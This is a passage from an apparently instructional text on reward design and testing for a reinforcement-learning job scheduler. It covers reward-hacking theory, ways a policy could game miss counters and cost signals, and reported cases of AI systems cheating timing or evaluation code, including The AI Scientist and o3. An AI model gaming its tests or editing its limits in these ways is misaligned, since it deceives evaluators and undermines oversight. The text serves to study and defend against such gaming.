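A mask can also enforce some weaker requirements. If the server may miss at most one hard deadline in any ten consecutive jobs, the mask can let the slack fall below zero only when the previous nine jobs were on time. This works for the server because abandoning one job never endangers the next. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* points out that, in general, such requirements still depend on an underlying scheduler that can enforce individual deadlines.

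Overload can also occur when an admitted job runs longer than its stated worst case. Suppose job A should need 3 slots and is due in 5, and job B needs 4 and is due in 7, but A actually takes 6. EDF keeps serving A even after its deadline, because that deadline is still the earliest, and both jobs finish late. If the server instead stops A after its 3 slots, B finishes on time and only A misses its deadline.

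## When the policy exploits the specification

Suppose the server's users find that 10% of their hard jobs miss the deadline, and that these are exactly the large ones. A penalty weight of 5 would explain this, because the best policy at that weight abandons every large job. But other faults cause the same misses, and raising the penalty would not fix every one of those faults.

| Cause | Why every large job misses its deadline | Remedy |
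|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off | The penalty weight is 5, so abandoning a large job returns 5 and finishing it returns 3 | A higher weight or a limit on misses |
| Wrong measurement | The policy may refuse jobs of more than 5 slots, and the miss counter leaves refused jobs out | Count every job that users submit |
| Poor learning | The weight is 8, but large jobs are rare and the policy has not yet learned to finish them | More or better training |
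| New conditions | The policy trained only on small jobs and learned to start the hard job in slot 7, which is too late for a large one | Train on the full range of jobs |

The next section describes tests that tell these causes apart.

Only the wrong trade-off and the wrong measurement lead to specification gaming, also called reward hacking. In both cases, the policy scores higher than EDF by missing deadlines. With poor learning, the policy scores 6.5 to EDF's 6.6, so training has not found the best policy. Under new conditions, the policy follows a rule that never missed a deadline in training.

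Poor learning can also hide a bad reward. If a policy starts by imitating EDF and is then trained on a reward for throughput alone, it may meet every deadline for a while because it has not yet learned that abandoning hard jobs increases its reward. Deadline misses then appear when someone improves the training algorithm.

Designers often adjust a reward until it gives good results in one particular training setup. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox also found that the reward that works best under one learning setup can be a poor choice under another. A designer who raises the penalty weight to make up for slow learning may therefore have to retune it after changing the algorithm.

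### When two objectives rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of gaming. They compare the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer wants, with a *proxy*, the reward that training uses. Let *J₁*(π) and *J₂*(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

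*J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).*

A proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another never improves the proxy while making the true objective worse.

We can show this with two policies in the server example. Suppose the owner considers a missed hard deadline as bad as losing 100 ordinary jobs, but the proxy counts only completed jobs.

| Policy | Proxy: jobs completed | True objective: jobs completed − 100 × misses |
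|---|---|---|
| EDF | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Abandon every hard job | 10 | −90 |

Knox applied the same comparison to published rewards for self-driving cars, using one policy that leaves the car parked and another that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. For example, if a reward gives 1 point for each step of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, four steps followed by a crash earn 3 points and staying parked earns none. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed this comparison gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

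A reward function can rank individual outcomes correctly and still favor a policy that takes too much risk. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50, which is the order people would choose. But a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it beats staying parked. A deadline reward can fail in the same way if it ranks a miss below an idle slot but makes a 10% risk of a miss worth taking.

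### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the wrong order, though it sometimes scores them as equal. If it also leaves out the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

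The first proxy is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. For example, suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.9, but their work is worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

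The argument is simplest if a policy can choose at random between other policies at the start of a run. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. For any third policy, some mixture of these two has the same return under the first reward, and some mixture has the same return under the second. If these mixtures were different, a mixture halfway between them would have a higher return than the third policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, which contradicts the assumption. The same mixture therefore matches the third policy under both rewards. Since this holds for every policy, both rewards rank all policies alike.

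Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set of policies contains at least two that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor scores every policy the same. The server example shows how much a proxy's safety depends on which policies are in the set. Suppose the policy decides once per window whether to finish the hard job, the true penalty weight is 100 and the proxy weight is 8.

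| Policy | Miss rate | Return at weight 8 | Return at weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every hard job | 0% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Abandon every large job | 10% | 6.5 | −2.7 |
| Abandon every small job | 90% | 2.1 | −80.7 |
| Abandon every hard job | 100% | 2.0 | −90 |
| Abandon 5% of small jobs at random | 4.5% | 6.4 | 2.2 |

The four deterministic policies rank in the same order under both weights, but the position of the random policy in the last row changes. It scores below abandoning every large job at a weight of 8 and above it at a weight of 100. At a weight of 8, a training run could therefore move from a 4.5% miss rate to a 10% miss rate while its score rises. If training continues to the best policy, the misses disappear, because finishing every hard job scores highest under both weights.

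A hackable proxy can still be usable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, and say that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite order. Some of these reversals do no harm, because training is unlikely to find a complicated policy that scores badly on the proxy, however good it is by the true objective.

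*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that unhackability is too strict a test of which proxies are reasonable, since only a rescaled copy of the true reward passes. The paper agrees that a definition of reward hacking should cover only reasonable proxies. Training a policy on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but this would arguably not be reward hacking, because the proxy was never a good one. The paper adds that the definition needs a threshold of true reward below which reward hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting rule formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

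EDF is a natural reference for a scheduler. With EDF as the reference, a penalty weight of 8 passes because the best policy under it never misses a deadline, and a weight of 5 fails because the best policy under it has a true return of −2.7. A reward can correlate with the true objective on the reference policy's records and still be a bad reward to train on. In the server example, EDF never misses a deadline, so plain throughput and the true objective agree on everything it does, yet training on plain throughput leads to a miss rate of 100%.

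Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimize rewards have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or limiting how hard training optimizes. A deadline mask restricts the policies. If it works correctly, every remaining policy has a miss rate of zero, so subtracting 100 points per miss doesn't change any policy's score. Ranking these policies by throughput alone then gives the same order as the true objective.

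### Larger networks and sudden failures

The theory covers when gaming is possible, but not how often it happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on this. They used four simulations: highway traffic, COVID-19 restrictions, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained policies on them and scored the policies by the true reward. To see what more capable policies would do, they varied the networks' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000.

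In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some cars on a ramp that joined a highway. The true reward favored short journeys, but the policy was trained on a proxy, the average speed of all cars. Small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But the average journey time got much worse because the stopped cars never arrived. A scheduler does the same when it abandons one long job to finish many short ones.

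Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies into three kinds. In *misweighting*, the proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly. In *ontological* misspecification, it measures a substitute for what matters, such as speed instead of journey time. In *scope* misspecification, it covers only part of the system, such as the traffic near the ramp.

| Kind of fault | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
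|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

Misweighting is a wrong trade-off, and the other two are wrong measurements. The wrong measurements did more damage here, but nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, and the count also depends on what the experimenters vary. One misweighted proxy in Riverraid counts as harmless in this table, but with longer training on a proxy of this kind, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

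In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and conclude that extrapolating from trends will not predict every failure. If a small scheduler meets its deadlines, that is therefore only weak evidence that a larger one trained on the same reward will meet them too.

Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even after training, except for average speed in the merging simulation. Larger networks weren't always worse. With a Riverraid proxy that rewarded survival and penalized shooting, they flew better and usually scored more points in the game.

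These were small networks trained from scratch for a single task, but more recent evidence comes from large language models that write and run programs. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, 16 of them previously undocumented. They argue that models trained on internet-scale data still exploit faulty objectives and constraints, and that their greater abilities can make the problem worse. These anecdotes show that gaming occurs in many kinds of system, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

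### Ways to game a scheduler's counters

The exploits in this section are hypothetical cases based on the server example. We note where researchers have documented similar behavior in a real experiment.

*Refusing jobs.* Suppose the policy may refuse any hard job, and the miss counter includes only accepted jobs. Refusing every hard job leaves all ten slots for ordinary jobs and returns 10, compared with 7 for finishing a small job and 3 for finishing a large one. No penalty weight changes this, because the policy never incurs the penalty. Pan and colleagues documented a similar case with the stopped cars in their simulation. Those cars still counted towards the average speed, but there were too few to affect it much.

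*Splitting jobs.* Suppose the policy may split a hard job into one-slot parts, and the counter treats each part as a job with its own deadline. An average window contains 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4 parts. If the server leaves two parts of every large job undone, it misses an average of 0.2 parts per window, or 4.5%. This satisfies a 5% limit and completes 6.7 jobs per window, slightly more than EDF, but the server never finishes a large job.

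Resubmitting a job can let the policy collect a shaping bonus repeatedly, as described earlier, and it can also reset the job's deadline. If the policy may cancel a hard job in slot 10 and submit it again as new, the job gets a new deadline and the counter records no miss. By repeating this in every window, the policy can avoid a recorded miss without ever finishing the job.

*Letting jobs expire.* Many systems delete a job when its deadline passes, which frees its place in the queue. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for every job that leaves the queue, whatever the reason. Abandoning a large job then returns 11 points, ten for ordinary jobs and one for the expired job, while finishing it still returns 3. The break-even weight rises from 7 to 8, so a designer who calculated 7 and chose 7.5 to be safe would get a policy that abandons every large job. The fault is in the counter, which counts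 expired jobs as finished, even though the behavior looks like a wrong trade-off and a higher weight does stop it.

Omer and colleagues documented a similar effect when they found extra packet losses under a penalty for waiting.

### AI systems that changed a limit or a clock

Some AI systems have met a time requirement by changing how it was enforced or measured. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system from Sakana AI that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write the code and run it. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

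This shows that a time limit is weak if the program under the limit can change it. It isn't clear evidence that the system was trying to evade control, because editing experiment code was its job. *The AI Scientist* recommends running the system inside a strict sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a later version that runs each experiment as a separate process, limits its access to files and monitors timeouts from the surrounding program.

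A policy can also interfere with the clock. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 did it in every run. METR suggests this may be because the model could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, although those tasks may also be harder. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes the most exploited task as speeding up a program that trains a model. *Hungry hungry reward hackers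 and how we catch them* reports that on another set of tasks about speeding up code, leading models exploited the evaluation system instead of improving the program.

Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in METR's test on one RE-Bench task. The model cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the task description said the work would help scientists with real-world research. It also seemed to recognize what it was doing in at least some cases. After it produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

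The model received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR attributes the cheating to a habit the model learned in training, where cheating was rewarded, and carried over to similar tasks. If so, the training score measured performance wrongly and the model kept the resulting behavior under new conditions, so correcting only the test score would not remove the habit.

People sometimes exploit the same weakness. METR pays people to do its tasks for comparison and rewards better results. It knows of only one case of a person cheating the way the models do, but in rare cases people have started their clock late.

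When a system games its tests, its results depend on how the evaluators score the gaming. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup.

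If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

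A miss rate can depend on scoring in the same way. If the server refuses every large job and finishes every small one, its miss rate is 10% when refusals count as misses and zero when they don't. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should therefore say how they counted refused, cancelled and resubmitted jobs.

### Gaming the cost signal

A learned multiplier can correct a wrong trade-off as long as the miss counter is accurate. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to optimizing a reward alone.

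The cost in a constrained problem can be hacked, just as the reward can, because someone has to define and measure it. The true cost is the share of submitted jobs that users don't get back on time, and the proxy is the share that the counter records. If the counter leaves out refusals, a policy that refuses every hard job has a recorded cost of 0% on those jobs, even though users lose all of them. A policy that accepts every hard job and misses the deadline on 5% has a recorded cost of 5%, so it looks worse even though users lose far fewer jobs.

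Raising the multiplier can even push the policy towards gaming. Suppose the policy can spend two slots writing an empty result for a hard job, and the counter accepts any result as a finished job. The policy then earns 1 point for the hard job and 8 for ordinary jobs, a total return of 9 whichever size the hard job is. Abandoning the hard job returns 10 − λ, where λ is the multiplier, so the empty result is better once λ exceeds 1. Finishing the job properly returns only 7 or 3, depending on its size, so it is never the best choice.

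With a limit of zero and a step size of 2, the first update raises λ from 0 to 2. The policy then switches to returning empty results, so the recorded miss rate falls to zero and λ stops rising. The training curves show that the policy met the constraint after one update, but users receive no real results. A fixed penalty of 8,000 would have the same outcome.

A deadline mask has the same weakness if it relies on the same record of completed work. Once the policy writes an empty result, the mask treats the job as finished and allows ordinary jobs in every remaining slot. Moving enforcement outside the reward helps only if the policy cannot manipulate the measurement.

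Penalizing the gaming that a monitor detects is risky. METR warns that this also rewards forms of gaming that the monitor misses, and cites an OpenAI finding that models trained not to exploit a task sometimes learned to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and then fixing them, instead of penalizing the model.

For the server, this means logging each job when the user submits it, before the policy can refuse, split or cancel it. A job counts as on time only if the user receives a complete, valid result by the original deadline, so refusals and empty results count as misses. Refusing a large job returns 10 − λ, the same as abandoning it, and an empty result returns 8 − λ. The break-even weights are again 3 and 7, and a learned multiplier can reach them.

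## Testing whether a trained policy keeps its deadlines

A designer can catch many faults in a reward before training by using it to score hand-written schedules. Other faults appear only in the trained policy, and when the deadline is hard, finding them requires testing the policy on a very large number of jobs.

### Ranking schedules before training

The designer writes several schedules for the same window, ranks them by judgement and runs each one through the actual reward code. The reward fails the test if a worse schedule gets a higher return than a better one. The table shows this test for a server window containing a large job with a hard deadline, at three penalty weights.

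| Rank by judgement | Schedule | Return at weight 5 | Return at weight 8 | Return at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish the hard job and 2 ordinary jobs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Finish the hard job and idle for 2 slots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Abandon the hard job and finish 10 ordinary jobs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Work on the hard job for 7 slots, then finish 3 ordinary jobs | −2 | −5 | −7 |

With a weight of 5, abandoning the hard job has the highest return, so training teaches the policy to abandon it. With a weight of 8, the best schedule has the highest return, but abandoning the job still returns more than finishing it and idling. The best policy never misses a deadline at this weight, but a half-trained policy that wastes slots could raise its return by abandoning large jobs. Only the weight of 10 ranks all four schedules correctly.

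The list should also include schedules that refuse, split or restart a hard job, or return an empty result. Running the real code can expose a faulty counter. For example, if the code gives credit for expired jobs and the weight is 5, abandoning the large job returns 6 instead of the 5 shown in the table.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Without ties, it is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The table has six pairs. A weight of 5 reverses two of them and scores 0.33, a weight of 8 reverses one and scores 0.67, and a weight of 10 reverses none and scores 1. Both schedules in a pair must start from the same state, because otherwise potential-based shaping can change which has the higher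 return.

In one study, 11 people with reinforcement learning experience chose between reward functions for a small grid game. They picked the one that trained better policies 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. In a harder task from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. Each group had only five or six people, so these averages are imprecise.

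A reward that orders 65 of 66 pairs correctly scores 0.97, even if the remaining pair ranks a schedule that misses a hard deadline above one that is on time. The designer should require the reward to order every pair of this kind correctly, whatever its overall score.

### Finding the indifference point

Ranking certain outcomes doesn't show how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, test this by comparing a safe option with a gamble. For a deadline, let *C* be the return of a careful policy that is always on time. A reckless policy returns *S* when it is on time and *F* when it misses. The two policies have the same expected return when the reckless one misses with probability

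*q = (S − C) / (S − F).*

This probability, *q*, is the *indifference point*. The reckless policy has the higher return if it misses less often than *q*. The reward fails the test if *q* is above the miss rate the owner can accept.

In the earlier example of a rare fault, skipping the three-slot check gains 3 jobs, while a miss subtracts the penalty *w* and loses the point for the hard job, so *q* = 3/(*w* + 1). With a weight of 8, skipping the check raises the expected reward if it causes a miss in fewer than one window in three. An owner who can accept one miss in 10,000 needs the weight of about 30,000 calculated earlier.

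The earlier driving reward gives 10 points for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when one trip in six ends in a crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km.

Knox and colleagues calculated such figures for the nine published driving rewards discussed earlier. Even under the most cautious reward, driving was worthwhile for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

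They consider the objection that a heavy crash penalty could teach a policy never to drive. They propose starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, while the true reward stays fixed. They also calculate returns without discounting. The designer of a scheduler should repeat both tests with the discount factor used in training, because discounting raises the break-even weights.

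### Tuning by trial and error

When a reward fails, the designer may be tempted to adjust it until a trained policy behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The player can't eat while thirsty, and the true score is the number of steps without hunger. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

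Researchers used Q-learning to train policies on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the true score accumulated during training. They then changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. A correlation of 1 between two rankings means the order did not change. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of only 0.07, and all four comparisons of discount factors and learning rates fell between 0.04 and 0.12. With 107 reward functions and four learning algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

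The score covers the whole training period, so a reward that slows learning ranks low even if the final policy is good. The low correlations therefore don't show that the final policies differ as much as the rankings do. They do support the earlier point that a designer may have to retune a reward after changing the algorithm.

In a second experiment, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had an hour to design a reward and choose a learning algorithm for the same game. In the easiest layout, with food and water in adjacent corners, 83% submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task. In the hardest layout, with them in opposite corners, 47% did. Similarly, a penalty weight can protect small jobs but not large ones.

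Most participants rated each situation by how good it seemed at that moment, without considering how rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to drink forever.

Booth and colleagues also examined 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, though their definition is broad, since it counts a participant if any one rejected reward did much better under any one algorithm.

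One recommendation is to define two rewards, one that states the real task and one that helps the algorithm learn. A scheduler's designer can then change the training reward and still judge every policy by the same measures, such as jobs completed and hard deadlines missed.

### Testing the trained policy

The test report should show missed deadlines separately from the return, for each job class and load level. With a penalty weight of 5, the server's policy has a higher return than earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling, and only the miss rates by job size show that it abandons every large job.

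The designer should run earliest deadline first (EDF) and at least one other simple rule on the same recorded workload as the trained policy. Under overload, EDF can make several jobs late even when only one had to miss its deadline, so EDF with admission control is a fairer comparison.

These comparisons need problems of realistic size. Nguyen and colleagues compared policies trained on their original reward with a rule derived from theory. The policies performed reasonably on problems of size 50, but at size 200 and above they never came close to the rule's performance during training.

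Logging each term of the reward separately shows where the return comes from. The policy described earlier, which restarts a hard job to collect a bonus, has a return of 16, of which 15 comes from the bonus and only 1 from finishing a job. Logging can also expose coding errors. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from the slack potential should add up to zero in every window, so a total of −8 in windows with a miss means the code never adds back the early penalty. Knox recommends plotting the shaped return and the original return side by side during training. If the first rises while the second falls, the added rewards are probably leading the policy away from the task.

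Next, the designer retrains with several penalty weights, such as 5, 8, 16 and 80, and checks whether the number of missed deadlines changes. In the server example, misses should stop once the weight passes 7. Each weight needs several training runs, because results can vary by chance. In a lecture at MIT, Wu (2024) says reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to the random seed, the network architecture and even the inherited code.

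Stress tests should include overload, bursts of arrivals and jobs that run longer than expected. A policy trained with one small hard job per window may learn to serve six ordinary jobs first. If two small hard jobs then arrive together, they need 8 of the 10 slots, and this policy misses at least one deadline that EDF would meet. The designer can plot the miss rate against load to find the load at which the policy starts to miss deadlines but EDF doesn't. The test workloads should also differ from those used in training. Marchesini and colleagues tested their robots in a larger arena with a new mix of fixed and moving obstacles.

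If the scheduler has a deadline mask, the designer should test the scheduler with the mask on and, in a simulator, with the mask off. If it misses a deadline with the mask on, the mask's code, its assumed run-times or its model of the system is wrong. If it misses many deadlines with the mask off, the policy depends on the mask, which is acceptable only if the mask is reliable.

### How many clean trials are enough

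Suppose the owner accepts at most one miss in 10,000 hard jobs, and the policy passes a test without missing any. Engineers call this zero-failure testing. If each job misses with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chance of no misses in *n* jobs is (1 − *x*)*ⁿ*, the formula that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use for independent trials. Setting this chance to 5% gives approximately

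*x = 3/n,*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean test of *n* jobs therefore bounds the miss rate at about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and a bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The 95% means that a policy with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. A soft limit of 5% needs only 59 clean trials.

Some general formulas require far more trials. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality to tests without failures. It would require about 150 million trials to bound the failure probability at one in 10,000, because the inequality does not account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

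If the test contains one miss, the same bound requires about 47,000 trials, and with two misses it requires about 63,000. The designer should fix the length of the test in advance, since extending a failed test until it passes lets more bad policies through. Choosing among many policies causes a similar problem. If 20 policies each miss one deadline in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes a test of 30,000 jobs without a miss. The chosen policy therefore needs another test on new jobs.

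The test also needs enough jobs of each class. In the server example, 30,000 windows contain only about 3,000 large jobs, enough to bound their miss rate at one in 1,000. To bound it at one in 10,000, the designer needs about 300,000 ordinary windows, or 30,000 windows generated with large jobs only.

All these figures assume that misses are independent. Salako and Zhao write that software failures cluster because inputs that cause failures may arrive together, one failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may steadily get worse. If misses come in groups of ten, a miss rate of one in 10,000 means one group per 100,000 jobs, so the test needs about 300,000 clean jobs. A cautious designer can treat each run from a fresh start as one trial. Thirty clean runs of 1,000 jobs can then only bound the share of runs with a miss at about 10%.

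Salako and Zhao combine test results with the assessor's confidence before the test. In their conservative analysis, an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident as a test without failures gets longer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which deals with autonomous vehicles, suggests that this initial confidence could come from simulation or from verifying the safety subsystems. For a scheduler, it could come from a verified deadline mask.

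No number of trials can show that the miss rate is exactly zero, but in a small system the designer can check every critical state. In the server example, the policy can cause a miss only by choosing something other than the hard job when that job has zero slack. If the policy observes just the time left and the remaining work, there are eight such states, one for each value from 1 to 8 that the two can share. A policy that always chooses the hard job in all eight never misses, provided the run-times are correct. A policy that randomly picks an ordinary job 0.1% of the time at zero slack will miss about 0.8% of large jobs if it uses up all their slack first.

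Larger systems have too many states to check one by one. Marchesini and colleagues used formal verification, a mathematical check of the trained network, to calculate how much of a region of states leads to an unsafe action. The method was too slow to use during training, but it can be used to check states that a simulation rarely reaches.

### Telling the causes apart

Ng explains in *Advice for applying Machine Learning* how to find out why a learned helicopter controller flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the problem is the simulator. Otherwise, the designer scores both the controller and the pilot with the training objective. If the pilot scores better, the learning algorithm has failed to optimize the objective. If not, the problem is the objective, because it doesn't reward good flying.

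For a scheduler, EDF can replace the pilot. The designer first confirms that EDF meets every deadline in the recorded workload, because if it misses any, the workload may be infeasible. The table shows how to distinguish the four faults described earlier. The submission log counts every job users submit, including refused ones.

| Fault | Misses recorded by the training counter | Misses in the submission log during training | Return in training, policy and EDF | Effect of a higher penalty |
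|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight of 5 | 10% | 10% | 6.8, 6.6 | Misses stop above a weight of 7 |
| Counter leaves out refused jobs | 0% | 10% | 7.3, 6.6 | None |
| Poor learning at a weight of 8 | 10% | 10% | 6.5, 6.6 | Uncertain |
| No large jobs in training | 0% | 0% | 7, 7 | None |

When a policy outscores EDF by missing deadlines, comparing the counter with the log shows whether the penalty weight or the measurement is wrong. The designer should make these comparisons on the training workload first. With a penalty weight of 8, the policy trained only on small jobs does as well as EDF on its training workload, but on the real workload it returns 6.1 and EDF returns 6.6. A designer who tested it only on the real workload could mistake this gap for poor learning.

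Raising only the penalty can mislead the designer. It may reduce misses caused by poor learning, because it pushes the policy harder towards finishing large jobs, but it can also hide a counter that credits expired jobs.

Knox and colleagues suggest examining a single bad schedule by changing it as little as possible to remove the fault, then comparing the returns of the two versions. In the case of an abandoned large job, missing the deadline gives the higher return at a weight of 5 but not at 8.

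### Monitoring and fallback

Counting missed deadlines gives little warning when the deadlines are hard. The monitoring program should also record the lowest slack each hard job reaches and compare actual run times with the assumed worst cases. It should track refusals, the number of times the mask or shield overrides the policy, and whether job sizes and loads stay within the tested range.

The system should switch to a verified scheduler, such as EDF with admission control, if a job runs longer than its stated worst case or the workload leaves the tested range. It must switch while there is still slack. In the server example with a large hard job, EDF finishes with a slot to spare if the switch comes after one ordinary job, but a switch after three is too late.

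For soft deadlines, the threshold should allow for random variation in the number of misses. If the true miss rate is 5% and jobs are independent, a batch of 100 has 10 or more misses about 3% of the time. A threshold of 12 misses would cause a false alarm in roughly one batch in 230, or more often if misses cluster.

Every retrained policy needs the full set of tests again, because Pan and colleagues found sudden failures in larger networks. Clean trials of the old policy don't count towards the 30,000 that the new one needs. Pan and colleagues also proposed detecting policies with such failures as a separate research task.
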